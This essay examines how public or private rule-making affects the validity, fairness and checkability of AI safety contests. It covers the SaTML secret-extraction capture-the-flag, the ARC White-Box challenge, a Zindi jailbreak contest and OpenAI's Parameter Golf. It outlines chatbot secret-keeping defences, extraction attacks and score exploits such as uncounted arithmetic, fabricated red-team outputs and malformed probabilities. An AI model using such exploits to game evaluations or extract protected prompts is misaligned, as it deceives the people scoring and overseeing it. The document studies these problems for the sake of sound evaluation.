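# Open Rule-Making in AI Safety Contests and the Integrity of Their Results

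## What a contest can make public, and what its score is meant to show

An AI safety contest is a test with published rules in which outsiders submit entries and organisers score and rank them, usually for prizes. The format comes from the wider field of machine learning. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) define an AI competition as a task with an objective scoring function, on which independent teams make many parallel attempts within a fixed period. They all worked at Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions. NeurIPS (2026), which runs a large machine-learning conference, accepted 16 competitions for its 2026 programme and values them for the "fair comparison of methods".

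A contest is a safety contest because of the task it sets. Some contests set attackers against defenders. In one track of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, which Murray, Gupta and Ananthakrishnan describe, five university teams built bots that tried to trick five other teams' coding assistants into unsafe behaviour. Some contests ask the public to find flaws in existing models. The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025 invited people to push anonymised AI agents into specific harmful acts, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the results. Others ask for a better algorithm for a problem that bears on safety. In the White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026, which the nonprofit Alignment Research Center ran with the contest platform AIcrowd, teams had to predict a neural network's average output from its weights more accurately than they could by running it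 on a comparable number of random inputs.

Red-teaming, the activity in the 2025 challenge's name, means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. A leaderboard is the public ranking of scores that teams watch while a contest runs. Those scores often come from a hidden test set, also called a held-out set, whose items or answers contestants cannot see. Some organisers add a private re-evaluation, a final scoring on fresh or hidden items after the public leaderboard closes. AIcrowd planned to base the White-Box challenge's prizes for the best score only on a final run of this kind.

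Written rules never cover every case, so organisers have to rule on whether to allow particular methods or entries. Many of these rulings concern loopholes, which are ways to raise the score that the rules permit or fail to exclude but that do not improve what the contest is meant to measure. The White-Box challenge limited how much arithmetic an entry could do, and for a while its counter gave 64-bit and 32-bit multiplications the same weight. Teams put two small numbers into one 64-bit slot and got two results from what counted as one multiplication, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026).

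In the same contest, one ruling began with a forum post, *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, in which marius_binner asked whether the 50 public test networks would count towards the prizes and, if so, whether teams could fit their entries to them. AIcrowd permitted this but warned that it was unlikely to help, because the prize ranking would come from new networks. So organisers can leave a loophole open when another part of the design gives teams little to gain from it. Open rule deliberation means that organisers settle such questions, along with rule changes and disputes, where all contestants or the whole public can read and take part.

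### Valid, fair and checkable

A score is useful only if people have reason to believe it. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents that do machine-learning work, measures "how trustworthy the score is" as well as how high it is. It covers two threats, tampering with the scoring code and leaks of test data into training. Contests need a wider idea of evaluation integrity, which means that a result is valid, fair and checkable by outsiders.

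A valid result measures what it claims to measure. Psychologists first faced this problem when studying traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies their term "construct validity" to tests of language models. Validity matters most when the thing being measured is abstract, such as "reasoning" or "safety". In the White-Box challenge, the score stands in for a distant goal. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that the group would eventually like to know whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in some unusual situation, and that trying huge numbers of inputs may not settle this. An entry that merely fools the arithmetic counter doesn't help answer that question, however high it ranks.

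A result is fair if every team reached it under the same rules. NeurIPS asks reviewers of contest proposals to check that ranking rules and tie-breakers are unambiguous, and whether the rules help groups with less computing power to compete. The second check goes further than equal treatment, but equal treatment is enough for rulings. This means that if the organisers let one team use a method, they let all teams use it, and all teams can find that out.

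A checkable result leaves outsiders with enough evidence to confirm it, or to show that it is wrong.

A contest result can easily be fair and checkable without being valid. Suppose a contest asks for a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot and lets ordinary ones through. The hidden test set holds 1,000 requests, half of them dangerous. The organisers copied the dangerous ones from an old archive whose writers put two spaces after each full stop, and wrote the harmless ones themselves, using one space. A team notices the difference in the practice examples and submits a filter that counts spaces. It sorts 970 requests correctly and wins. The result is fair because every team worked under the same rules. It is checkable because the organisers publish the items, the entries and the logs afterwards, so anyone can run the winning filter and get 97% again. But it isn't valid, because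 the filter responds only to spacing and would do no better than a coin toss if all the requests had the same spacing.

If the organisers fixed the spacing but told only one team, by email, that filters may call a second AI model for help, the winning score might measure real filtering and anyone might be able to reproduce it, but it would be unfair. If they fixed the spacing and treated every team alike but deleted the items and logs when the contest ended, the score could be sound, but outsiders would have to take the organisers' word for it.

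A flaw like the one in the spacing example has occurred in a real contest. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest to detect artificial "alien" signals planted in radio telescope data. The organisers had carefully matched the averages of the planted signals to the background, but they had generated the signals at a lower numerical precision, and the tiny statistical difference was enough to reveal the answers.

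Publishing evidence makes a result easier to check almost by definition. Its effect on validity is harder to predict and depends on which material the organisers publish.

### Five things that can be open or closed

Organisers have at least five separate decisions to make about openness.

| What organisers can open | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| The written rules | Newcomers, who can plan an entry; readers, who learn what the score counts | Organisers, who give up some room to decide case by case |
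| Rulings and the debate behind them | Contestants who would otherwise miss a decision; organisers, who receive error reports | Teams that play straight, while others copy a loophole from the discussion |
| Entries, including defences | Later researchers; outsiders who want to re-run the winner | Teams that give away their work; users of any product with the same defence |
| Test items and answers | Anyone who wants to see whether the items measure the right thing | Readers of later scores, once models have trained on the items; possible victims, where the items are working attacks |
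| Scores reported back | Contestants, who see what works; outsiders, who can spot odd patterns | Readers of the ranking, if teams tune entries to the reported scores |

A contest can therefore be transparent in five different ways, and a sensible organiser may choose a different degree of openness for each. In particular, an organiser can publish the rules without publishing the test items. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests abstract reasoning in AI systems and is separate from the Alignment Research Center, publishes its testing policy and benchmarking code but restricts its most private tasks to a small number of trusted parties. The prize conditions for its 2026 competition also require teams to release their solutions as open source before they receive official private scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) recommends a similar combination for AI benchmarks in general, with secret test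 sets and a scoring process that others can audit.

Of the five, the written rules are the easiest to make public, and a contest can hardly run without them. NIST, the US standards agency, protects the closed test in its generative AI challenges with public rules that forbid contestants to examine the test data by hand or pass it to anyone else. But publishing rules once isn't always enough. When the White-Box challenge entered its second phase, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) warned teams that code acceptable in the first phase could now disqualify them.

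A contest can make its rulings and debate partly public. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) invited complaints about the cost rules on a public forum, with prizes of $500 to $5,000 for useful contributions, but asked people to report security problems by private email. Contestants therefore have to judge whether a problem concerns the cost rules or security, and a flaw in the scorer can concern both.

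A team that publishes its method halfway through a contest helps its rivals, but it gives up much less by waiting until after the deadline. Organisers who want the methods therefore tend to ask for them late or make the prize money conditional on them. In the White-Box challenge, a winner who refuses to release code under an open-source licence forfeits the prize to the next eligible team, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*. Publishing defences raises a further difficulty, since somebody may want to keep using them. Even so, the organisers of a 2024 secret-keeping contest published all the accepted defences along with the attacks on them (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*).

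The sharpest disagreement is about test items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing each item with each model's response to it, because overall scores conceal bad tests. Its evidence is persuasive. The researchers took 1,000 puzzles meant to test simple deduction, such as working out which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of, and used a statistical method to group puzzles on which models tended to succeed or fail together. The three resulting groups followed the correct answer: "sheep" in one, almost only "wolf" in another, and "mouse" and "cat" in the third. A model's score therefore depended partly on which animals it tended to name, which has little to do with deduction and could not have been seen from the overall percentage.

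By contrast, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, withhold their attack prompts and the code that produces them, but publish their scoring rubric, the stages of their scoring process and their measured error rates. MLCommons is a benchmarking organisation, and a jailbreak is a prompt crafted to get past a model's safeguards. The team withholds this material partly to prevent misuse and partly to keep the scores valid, because developers can train a model on known prompts and raise its score without making it more robust. Test material in a model's training data is known as contamination, and *Double Blind Evals* (2026) cites evidence that it inflates scores more when there is more of it and when the model is larger.

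These positions are closer than they first appear, because the argument for item-level release allows for held-out items, access limited to verified people, and publication after a fixed delay. Some benchmarks already publish half their items and withhold the rest. The remaining dispute is mostly about the default and who has to justify departing from it. The case for withholding seems clearly stronger for a test made of working attacks than for a deduction puzzle about wolves. A harmful prompt stays harmful after the contest ends, while a published puzzle can only damage later scores.

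Publishing detailed results can help expose suspicious entries, but it can also mislead readers. In the White-Box challenge, the public record showed how much computing each entry had used on each network. This let marius_binner notice an entry that used exactly the same amount on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, a pattern very unlikely to arise by chance. Maple and colleagues hold back each system's results for each type of harm until they can attach margins of error, because a precise-looking figure that is wrong can mislead buyers and damage a developer. NIST lets participants publish their own results but bars them from using their rankings in advertisements.

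Each of the five can also be made partly public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on independent reviews of AI developers, distinguishes four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. A statement alone gives some assurance but very little accountability. IMDA (2026), a Singapore government body, first published key observations from its red-teaming challenge and promised the detailed findings for later in the year. MLCommons limits its full records to authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and a member organisation has reviewed the attack code. This is better than no review, but an outsider who doubts a score still has to trust someone with access.

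### The dispute over open deliberation

The central question is whether a contest's results gain or lose integrity when contestants and organisers argue about the rules in public.

Supporters of open deliberation argue mainly that it is fairer and makes a contest easier to check. Every team can read the same answer, a crowd of competitors finds errors that a small staff would miss, and outsiders can see why a disputed entry kept its score. Sculley and colleagues report a median of 1,400 forum messages per featured Kaggle competition in one year. They credit large communities of competitors with finding and fixing leaks quickly, but they would still treat test data as compromised as soon as anyone shares it online.

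People who want to keep more of the discussion private worry mainly about the validity of the results. If a weakness in the scorer is discussed publicly, every team learns about it, and explaining how a defence works helps anyone trying to break it. The text also stays online, where later AI models may train on it.

Both sides could cite the same forum post from the White-Box challenge. In it, the contestant williawa showed that the counter recorded no more arithmetic for forty batches of work than for one, included code that reproduced the error, and said the top entry was already exploiting it. The organisers corrected the counter and re-scored the affected entries, but until then any reader of the forum could have exploited the error too.

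## Answering rule questions in public or in private

When a contestant asks whether the rules permit a method, organisers can answer that person alone or answer everybody. The case for answering everybody rests on fairness:

1. Written rules leave some cases open.
2. A ruling on an open case can change what an entry is able to score.
3. A team that knows the ruling therefore has an advantage over a team that doesn't.
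4. Teams should win because their entries are better, and not because the organisers told them more about the rules.

If all of this is true, organisers who make a ruling should tell every contestant.

Rules leave gaps and sometimes contradict each other. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026), the rules page for a red-teaming contest on a data-science platform, gives the public leaderboard's share of the test data as about 30% in one paragraph and about 20% in another.

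Missing a ruling hurts a team's score much more when the ruling concerns a method that works. A team that missed AIcrowd's answer about fitting entries to the White-Box challenge's public networks lost little, because the method was unlikely to help.

A private answer can make one team twice as likely to win as another team with the same idea. Suppose two teams each have a 10% chance of winning a prize, and both think of a trick that would double that chance if the organisers accept it. One team asks privately, hears that the trick is fine and now has a 20% chance. The other team doesn't ask, and it puts the risk of disqualification for using the trick at 60%. Using it would give the team a 40% chance of staying in the contest and so only an 8% chance of winning (40% of 20%). It does better to leave the trick out and keep its 10% chance.

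If the rule looks ambiguous to everyone, a private answer can fairly be defended on the grounds that the second team was free to ask too. That defense is weak if the written rule seems to forbid the trick, because careful readers then have no reason to ask, and a private "yes" rewards whoever took the rule less seriously.

The idea that nobody should win through better access to the organisers is familiar outside contests. *14.211 Release of acquisition information*, a US federal purchasing rule, requires officials who release information about a planned purchase to give it to all prospective bidders, as nearly as possible at the same time. Zindi applies the same idea to contestants, who can't share code privately outside their team and must offer any code they do share outside it to everyone on the platform.

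However, equal treatment alone does not justify open deliberation. Organisers would treat teams just as equally if they answered nobody. GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, comes close to this in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*. It reserves the right to change the judging criteria without notice and refuses all correspondence about its decisions. This treats teams equally in a sense, but it favours those willing to take a risk on an unclear rule. Equal treatment also gives no reason to let outsiders listen, or to let contestants debate a ruling before the organisers make it, because the organisers could simply email the ruling to all entrants.

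### The SaTML secret-keeping contest

In early 2024, the organisers of one contest privately gave some teams an answer, realised it was wrong and had to correct it publicly. The contest was for SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. It was a capture-the-flag contest, a computer security format in which teams try to obtain a hidden piece of data. The data here was a random string of six letters and digits, which the organisers put in a chatbot's system prompt, the instructions the chatbot receives before the user writes anything.

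Debenedetti and colleagues report that defending teams could add instructions to the system prompt, a Python program that altered the chatbot's replies, and a prompt for a second language-model call that edited them. Each could be at most 512 characters. Teams could defend two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The organisers also checked that each defended chatbot could still answer ordinary questions, because one that refused every request would never reveal its secret.

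Attackers began with an unscored reconnaissance phase, in which they could talk to every defence as much as they liked. In the evaluation phase, each defence held one fixed secret and each team had ten guesses at it. A team that guessed correctly scored (1,050 − 50*c* + *b*) × 0.85ⁿ points, where *c* is the number of conversations it had opened with that defence, *b* is a bonus of up to 200 for being early, and *n* is the number of teams that had broken the defence. For example, the first of two teams to break a defence, using three conversations, got 1,100 × 0.85², or about 795 points. The defence that the fewest teams broke won.

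Of the 163 teams that registered, 39 submitted a total of 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44. Attackers then held 137,063 conversations. About 4% of these succeeded, and together they broke every defence at least once.

The rules were at first unclear about how much work the filters could do. In December 2023 a GitHub user raised the problem publicly and gave an example of a defence that exploited it. Its Python program passed the whole conversation to the second language-model call, which wrote the reply itself. A model that has never seen the secret can't leak it, so the defence would have been very strong, but it would not have tested whether a chatbot can protect a secret it holds. The organisers ruled out such defences on 20 December in an announcement to all teams, *Rules clarification and cash prize increase* (SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF, 2023). The deadline was then 15 January, so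 a team that had built one still had more than three weeks to replace it.

In the same announcement, the organisers encouraged teams to contact them if they weren't sure whether a defence was acceptable. This was sensible advice, but it meant that some rulings might reach only the teams that asked.

The next disputed case was a chatbot that wrote only in capital letters. The rules disqualified defences that made a chatbot much less useful, and gave "responding in unnatural language or format" as an example. The organisers quoted this passage to everyone on 15 January, in SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Defense submission deadline soon* (2024). It was unclear whether the passage covered replies in capitals, since they look odd but anyone can read them.

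The answer mattered because the secrets mixed upper-case and lower-case letters, and a filter that puts every reply in capitals hides the original case. If all six characters are letters, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to capitalise them. An attacker who knew the letters but had to guess their case would have less than a one-in-six chance of succeeding within ten guesses.

On 30 January, while reconnaissance was under way, the SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF organisers admitted that they had told a small number of teams that replies in capitals were fine, although the rules stated otherwise. In *Scoring rules, start time of the Evaluation phase, and other information* (2024), they apologised for "not keeping all discussion of this type public" and called the situation "currently unfair to other teams".

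By then the problem was hard to fix because submissions had closed on 24 January. Teams that had obeyed the written rule couldn't start using capitals even if the organisers now permitted them. The organisers could have reopened submissions for everyone, or thrown out the affected defences and so punished teams for believing what the organisers had told them. Instead they took three defences offline on the morning of 31 January and restored them the next afternoon, after minimal changes that stopped the replies in capitals. On 1 February they announced this to everyone and named the three defences: Hestia's and RSLLM's for Llama 2, and suibianwanwan's for GPT-3.5. Scoring began at the end of 4 February, so attackers had about four days to explore the corrected versions.

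The repair conflicted with another rule, posted on the SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF website, that barred defenders from changing their defences once reconnaissance began. Three teams now had defences that differed from the versions their rivals had already started probing. The changes were small and probably gained the teams little, but a public answer before the deadline would have made them unnecessary.

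In the same post as the apology, the organisers invited contestants to share useful tools, but warned them not to reveal exact attack methods or secrets and asked them to check privately when in doubt. This is consistent with the apology, because a contestant who asks in public whether a tool gives away an attack may give it away by asking. By contrast, every defender needed to know whether capitals were acceptable.

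### What a public ruling gives away

The main objection to public rulings is that a question can reveal the asker's method. A team that asks on a forum whether its filter may put replies in capitals tells its rivals what the filter does. Someone who hopes to use a trick therefore has good reason not to ask about it in public, while someone who wants it banned can describe it freely, as the GitHub user did in December.

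In the SaTML contest such information was valuable because attackers couldn't see the defences' code. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the most successful attackers worked out exactly how defences operated. *SaTML 2024 LLM CTF Write-up* (Repossi, 2024) gives a defender's account. Repossi's chatbot offered attackers the same fake secret every time, and many teams noticed this during reconnaissance. The defence eventually failed in 11 of 73 attempts.

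The public correction about capitals may have given attackers a similar clue. Debenedetti and colleagues' later account of the winning defences shows that both Hestia and RSLLM changed capitalisation. Hestia's Python program put the text in capitals, and its second language-model call then restored normal capitalisation. A rival who first met such a defence after the repair would have seen no obvious sign in the replies that the capitalisation had been changed. That rival could have learned from the announcement of 1 February that Hestia's Llama 2 defence had recently been producing capitals. This is an inference from comparing the announcement with the later paper, and nobody has shown that an attacker used the clue.

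There is also no evidence that the announcement changed the result. According to SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (2024), Hestia's two defences finished first and second among all defences, and attackers broke them only three times. RSLLM took second prize with its corrected Llama 2 defence, which five teams broke. Hestia might have done even better without the announcement, but it could have avoided three breaks at most. At least two of those came from WreckTheLine, the winning attacker, which broke every defence except its own.

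Attackers also had other ways to learn about the capitals. Anyone who talked to the three defences before 31 January could have seen the capitals in use. Many contestants expected rivals to build defences like their own, and the two best attacking teams had methods for recovering lost capitalisation. So the clue probably helped attackers little here. It could help a lot in a contest with no free exploration, where an announcement might be the only way to learn how a defence works.

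Organisers can reveal less about a team's plans by taking questions privately and publishing only the ruling. If the SaTML organisers had announced in early January that replies in capitals were unacceptable, attackers would have learned that some team had probably considered them, but not which team. The organisers named the teams in February because they had already put the defences online and then changed them, and attackers needed to know which ones to test again. An earlier public ruling would therefore have been fairer and revealed less.

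Keeping the asking team anonymous works less well when the ruling describes an unusual idea. If a team invents a clever filter and the organisers announce that exactly that kind of filter is allowed, every other defender can copy it without knowing whose it was.

Organisers can then word the ruling more generally. "Filters may change the appearance of a reply if an ordinary user can still read it comfortably" would have dealt with capitals without mentioning them. But teams would again have to guess what the ruling covers, because people disagree about, for example, whether a page of capitals is comfortable to read.

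Organisers can also delay publication. US financial regulators already do this when firms ask how a rule applies to them. The CFTC, which oversees futures and other derivatives markets, generally has to publish the request and its reply, but it can keep them confidential for up to 120 days after replying. According to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), staff grant the delay if they find the request for it reasonable.

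A contest can't copy the 120-day delay unchanged. The SaTML contest took 108 days from the opening of registration to the last scored attack, so a ruling published after that delay would have come out too late for any other team to use. A shorter delay protects a defender from rivals who might copy the idea, but it also gives those rivals less time to use the ruling. It protects the defender much less from attackers, who start later and can read old announcements.

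One idea in a similar eCFR rule seems to suit contests better. If staff refuse to keep a request confidential, the person who made it can withdraw it within 30 days, and staff then neither answer nor publish it. A contest organiser could likewise show a team how its question would appear in public, before giving any answer, and let the team withdraw it. A team that withdrew would know no more about the rules than its rivals, so the fairness argument wouldn't apply.

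### Hair-splitting and unanswered questions

Another objection is that public rulings become precedents, and contestants will argue about how far each one extends. The capitals ruling could easily have started such an argument. In Debenedetti and colleagues' account, RSLLM's Llama 2 defence put every reply in lower case and didn't restore the capitals. If this was the corrected version, the organisers accepted all-lower-case text after rejecting all-capitals text, even though both hide the same information about a secret. The distinction is defensible because lower-case text is easier to read, but a contestant who knew only that all-capitals text was unacceptable couldn't have been sure that lower-case text was allowed.

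Private rulings don't remove this problem. The organisers still have to decide about lower case when somebody asks, and they may give different teams different answers without noticing. If the rulings are public, contestants can point out the inconsistency, which is tiresome for the organisers but useful to everyone else. Organisers can limit the arguing by stating a rule's purpose along with the ruling, as the SaTML organisers did in December when they explained that the banned defences went against the competition's aim. They can also keep the final say, as Zindi does by reserving the right to disqualify entries that violate "the spirit of the challenge". This stops some arguments but gives contestants little idea of what to expect.

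Public discussion also takes time, which contest organisers often lack. SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Slight scoring change, other reminders* (2024) records that the organisers were still adjusting the bonus for early breaks hours before scoring began, after feedback from several teams. But organisers can publish a ruling without debating it in public, and answering everyone at once can take less time than answering people one by one. When contestants' feedback led the SaTML organisers to reveal a sample question from their test of chatbots' usefulness, they sent it to all teams in a single message, SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Delay of the Defense phase deadline* (2024).

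The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge, which Zindi ran from 20 March to 19 April 2026, drew many public questions but fewer public answers. It offered $5,000 in prizes for prompts that made African language models respond unsafely, especially in African languages. Contestants submitted text files containing their prompts and the models' responses. In *Scoring Update* on 24 March, meganomaly (2026) announced on Zindi's behalf that Zindi would score entries more strictly, including by checking that the responses were believable, and would re-score every entry.

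In the thread below, the contestant Koleshjr asked how Zindi enforced this, since people could edit their files. Another contestant replied that a made-up response had already passed, but said they didn't advise anyone to try it. Koleshjr then proposed that the organisers run every prompt themselves. Within one discussion, contestants had found a serious flaw, told everyone how to exploit it and suggested a good remedy. Joseph_gitau complained of scoring zero for attacks that worked and pasted in part of a prompt as evidence, which showed rivals how it disguised its request. The thread ends with Koleshjr asking for updates.

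A fuller answer came on 13 April, six days before the contest closed. In *Feedback on Final Evaluation* (2026), meganomaly told all contestants that the organisers would re-run attacks against the models and count only failures they could reproduce. This removed most of the reward for inventing responses, though it's unclear whether the thread prompted it. For the 20 days before this post, anyone reading the discussion knew that a fabricated response had passed. Meganomaly also explained that there was no strict limit on the number of prompts in a submission, which Koleshjr had assumed in March was three. Teams that had been holding back all heard this at the same time, although it would have helped them more in March.

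In the thread under the April post, a contestant called Brainiac asked which software version, numerical precision and randomness setting the organisers would use, because the same prompt can produce different responses under different settings. Four people upvoted the question, and nobody answered it there. This was fair in the narrow sense that every team that relied on the thread was equally uninformed, but a team with a genuine attack could still lose credit because its computer was set up differently from the organisers'.

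The public posts let outsiders compare what the organisers promised with what they later reported. In April, meganomaly wrote that humans would carry out the final evaluation and would consider each participant's two best submissions. *Final Scores Are Live* (meganomaly, 2026), posted on 29 May, described a process in which several language models judged the quality of the attacks, reproducibility tests followed, and only one submission per participant or team counted. It mentioned no human judges. Counting one submission instead of two may be harmless if the organisers took the better one. The switch to AI judges is harder to defend, because a team that had written its explanations for human readers in April had no chance to rewrite them.

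## Telling a loophole from a legitimate method

The SaTML organisers first accepted replies in capitals and then rejected them. If they had answered publicly, all the teams would have known about the change, but the organisers still would not have known which answer was right. To work that out, they needed a way to tell a loophole from three things that resemble it.

A legitimate method, however odd it looks, makes an entry better at what the contest is meant to measure. A loophole raises the score without doing that, and no written rule excludes it. A rule violation breaks a rule the organisers wrote down. For example, a Zindi contestant who privately shares code outside the team breaks the rules whether or not the code raises anybody's score. A bug in the scorer is a mistake in the program or answer key that produces the scores, and it can do harm even if nobody exploits it. OpenAI's *Why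 we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 programming problems that one of the company's models had not reliably solved. In 35.5% of them, the tests required such specific details that they rejected working solutions.

A bug can turn into a loophole, as the White-Box challenge's faulty arithmetic counter did once teams began packing their multiplications.

Rereading the rules rarely settles whether a method is a loophole, because a loophole is a case the rules missed. A more useful test is whether the gain would survive on fresh data, with the score and any resource the contest limits measured correctly. The filter that counts spaces would fail on fresh, evenly spaced requests. The packed multiplications would work just as well on new networks, but they fail the test because the entries did more arithmetic than the counter recorded.

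The test assumes that organisers know exactly which quantity they want to measure, but often they find out only when an entry forces them to choose. This happened repeatedly in Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026. It was a general machine-learning contest, not a safety one, but contestants and organisers argued about its rules publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Because its score has an exact mathematical definition, it is often possible to work out who was right.

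### What Parameter Golf measured

Contestants trained a small language model to predict text from web pages. The model and its code had to fit into 16 MB. Training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100s, a powerful AI chip, and scoring had a separate ten-minute limit. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries, and the company also used the contest to look for talented researchers.

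A language model reads text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or part of one, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The contest charged it −log₂ *p* bits for each token, where *p* is the probability it had given to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half paid 1 bit, and one that gave it 1% paid about 6.6 bits. The score was the total charge divided by the length of the text in bytes, where a byte is roughly one English letter:

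bits per byte = −Σₖ log₂ *p*(*t*ₖ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁) ÷ number of bytes

Lower scores are better. In the account *Parameter Golf*, contestant leon2k2k2k notes that a model that had learned nothing and gave all 256 possible bytes the same probability would score 8. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244, and the best valid entry scored 1.0565.

The formula has a practical meaning that helps with the disputes. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), an academic analysis of the entries, describes the score as the number of bits needed to encode each byte with a compression scheme based on the model's predictions. If Alice compresses the web pages this way and sends them to Bob, who has the same model, he must be able to restore them exactly. He works from the beginning, and the only text he knows at each point is what he has already restored. If Bob couldn't restore the pages from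 the number of bits that an entry claims, the claimed score is wrong.

OpenAI gave contestants the data, including the test documents, and the scoring scripts, and contestants ran the scoring themselves before submitting. The documents were held out only in the sense that nobody was supposed to train on them beforehand. Unlike the White-Box organisers, OpenAI had no fresh test items in reserve, so it relied heavily on its rules about using the text.

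### Odd methods that pass

One large early gain required no change to the model. As Paudel and Sheshappanavar explain, the standard procedure cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had to predict the start of each block with almost no preceding text. Contestants instead moved a window forward 64 tokens at a time, which gave each scored token 960 tokens of context. This lowered the score by 0.032 and took 16 times as much computing. The gain is real, even though the method might look like gaming the scorer, because anyone could use the same sliding window on any new document.

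OpenAI accepted as valid an entry that used test-time training, which means adjusting a model while it is being evaluated, though it said such entries needed careful review. The contestant, samacqua, scored a piece of a document, trained a small add-on to the model on that piece, and then scored the next piece. The entry discarded that training at the end of each document. Bob could do the same, because he would have restored each piece before training on it.

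A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, wastes space if "the", "The" and "THE" each need a separate token. One entry saved the space by putting everything in lower case, and the organisers ruled it out. A later entry, CaseOps, also used lower case but added markers to show where the capitals belonged, so that "NASA" became a marker followed by "nasa". The markers make it possible to restore the original text, which can't be done from lower case alone because nothing shows that "nasa" should be "NASA". leon2k2k2k reports that CaseOps stayed at the frontier for the rest of the contest.

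A dispute on the last day was harder to judge. An entry by ndokutovich (2026) read the test text once to prepare hints for the model before the evaluation clock started. The timed part took between 553 and 576 seconds, against a limit of 600. Another contestant, dexhunter, pointed out that moving the preparation inside the timed part would give the same score, and that the rules were unclear about whether the clock should include it. Nothing was wrong with the predictions themselves, but if the preparation would have pushed the entry past 600 seconds, part of its score came from time that other teams didn't have, much like the uncounted multiplications in the White-Box challenge.

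The test also misses some gains that come from luck. Maio (2026), in *Return to the Competition*, rented machines that were supposed to be identical and found that one took 91 milliseconds per training step and another 216. The faster machine could train on 2.4 times as much text in ten minutes. A model trained on more text really is better, so the gain would survive on fresh data, but readers would learn nothing from it about Maio's method. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by rerunning every entry it placed on the official record leaderboard.

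### The rulings of late March

Contestants submitted entries as pull requests, which are proposals to change shared code, each with a public comment thread. Those who believed they had the best score usually put "Record" at the start of the title. In the last week of March, some of the claimed scores fell from around 1.1 bits per byte to around 0.1. That should have made everyone suspicious, because a score of 0.1 means compressing web pages to about an eightieth of their original size.

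The first of these disputes concerned repeated scoring. *Record* (minh-stakc, 2026) trained on each document in several rounds, re-scored the whole document after every round and kept only the last score. This lowered the entry's score from 1.1264 to 0.8186. By the last round, the model had already trained on the text it was predicting, and the organiser valerio-oai closed the entry as "equivalent to training on test".

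The next case was less obvious. On 26 March, himanshudongre (2026) submitted *Record*, an entry that used n-grams, or runs of *n* tokens. The program kept a table of how often each run appeared in the text it had already scored, and used it to help predict what came next. This is reasonable in itself, because web pages are full of repeated menus and cookie notices. The table helped little at the start, when it was nearly empty, so the program went through all the text once and then rescored the first 15 sections with the full table. himanshudongre claimed a score of 0.1434.

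Another contestant, MatoTeziTanka, asked whether this broke the rule that a model could train only on tokens it had already been evaluated on. The program had evaluated those tokens, but the table now held information from later in the text. In reply, himanshudongre argued that the model never changed, that the program didn't pick the better of two scores, and that a table of counts isn't a trained model. They compared the method to re-reading the first chapter of a book after finishing the book. They accepted that this was a grey area and asked valerio-oai for a ruling.

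These were fair arguments about the written rule, which didn't cover going through the text twice, but they don't justify the score. Bob can't restore the first chapter using counts from chapters he hasn't received. The full table also included the tokens that the program was scoring for the second time, so it could "predict" even a phrase that appeared only once. The organiser closed the entry because on the second pass "you're evaling tokens you've trained on in the first". The organiser used the same words to close the entry in *Record* (aamodbhatt, 2026), which claimed 0.118 with a model that scored about 1.16 on its own.

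On 27 March the organisers went further and disallowed hashed n-gram caches, even those that went through the text only once. A hashed cache saves memory by letting different runs of tokens share a slot. The organiser closed RoyiRa's entry (2026, *Record*), which claimed 0.1003, because the caches didn't produce proper probabilities and looked ahead to the correct token when mixing their predictions with the model's.

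Suppose there are 1,024 possible tokens and the program has encountered the current context four times. Because unrelated runs share the slots, the table shows a count of two for every token after this context. The program looks up only the token that really came next, divides two by four and reports a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 1 bit. It would have reported 0.5 for any other token as well, so the probabilities add up to 512 instead of 1. If the program divided by the correct total, 2,048, each token would get a probability of 1/1,024 and the loss would be 10 bits. The table contains no information about which token comes next, but the faulty calculation makes its predictions look very accurate.

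A real entry showed how large this effect could be. Idan3011 (2026), in *[Closed] Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU (val_bpb=0.2722)*, had already tried to correct the probabilities and reported 0.3922. AnirudhRahul, another contestant, reran the method on 27 March with the right total and got 1.5134, worse than the model's 1.1478 without any n-grams. Idan3011 closed the entry the same day and later attributed the earlier gains to an error in the denominator.

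### Was the ban retroactive?

On the morning of 27 March, Maio published an article about reaching 0.9642 with an n-gram cache. By that evening the organisers had banned the technique, "retroactively" in Maio's word. Maio, who had five dollars left for computing, thought the ban was unfair and quotes the rules as saying that "evaluation methods are unrestricted".

The complaint is weak where a cache had the faults that valerio-oai described. The organisers had always asked for the lowest bits per byte, and a number based on probabilities that add up to 512 was never a bits-per-byte score, so they didn't need a new rule to reject it. The complaint is stronger as an objection to the time and money contestants spent on methods that a clearer definition, published on the first day, would have ruled out.

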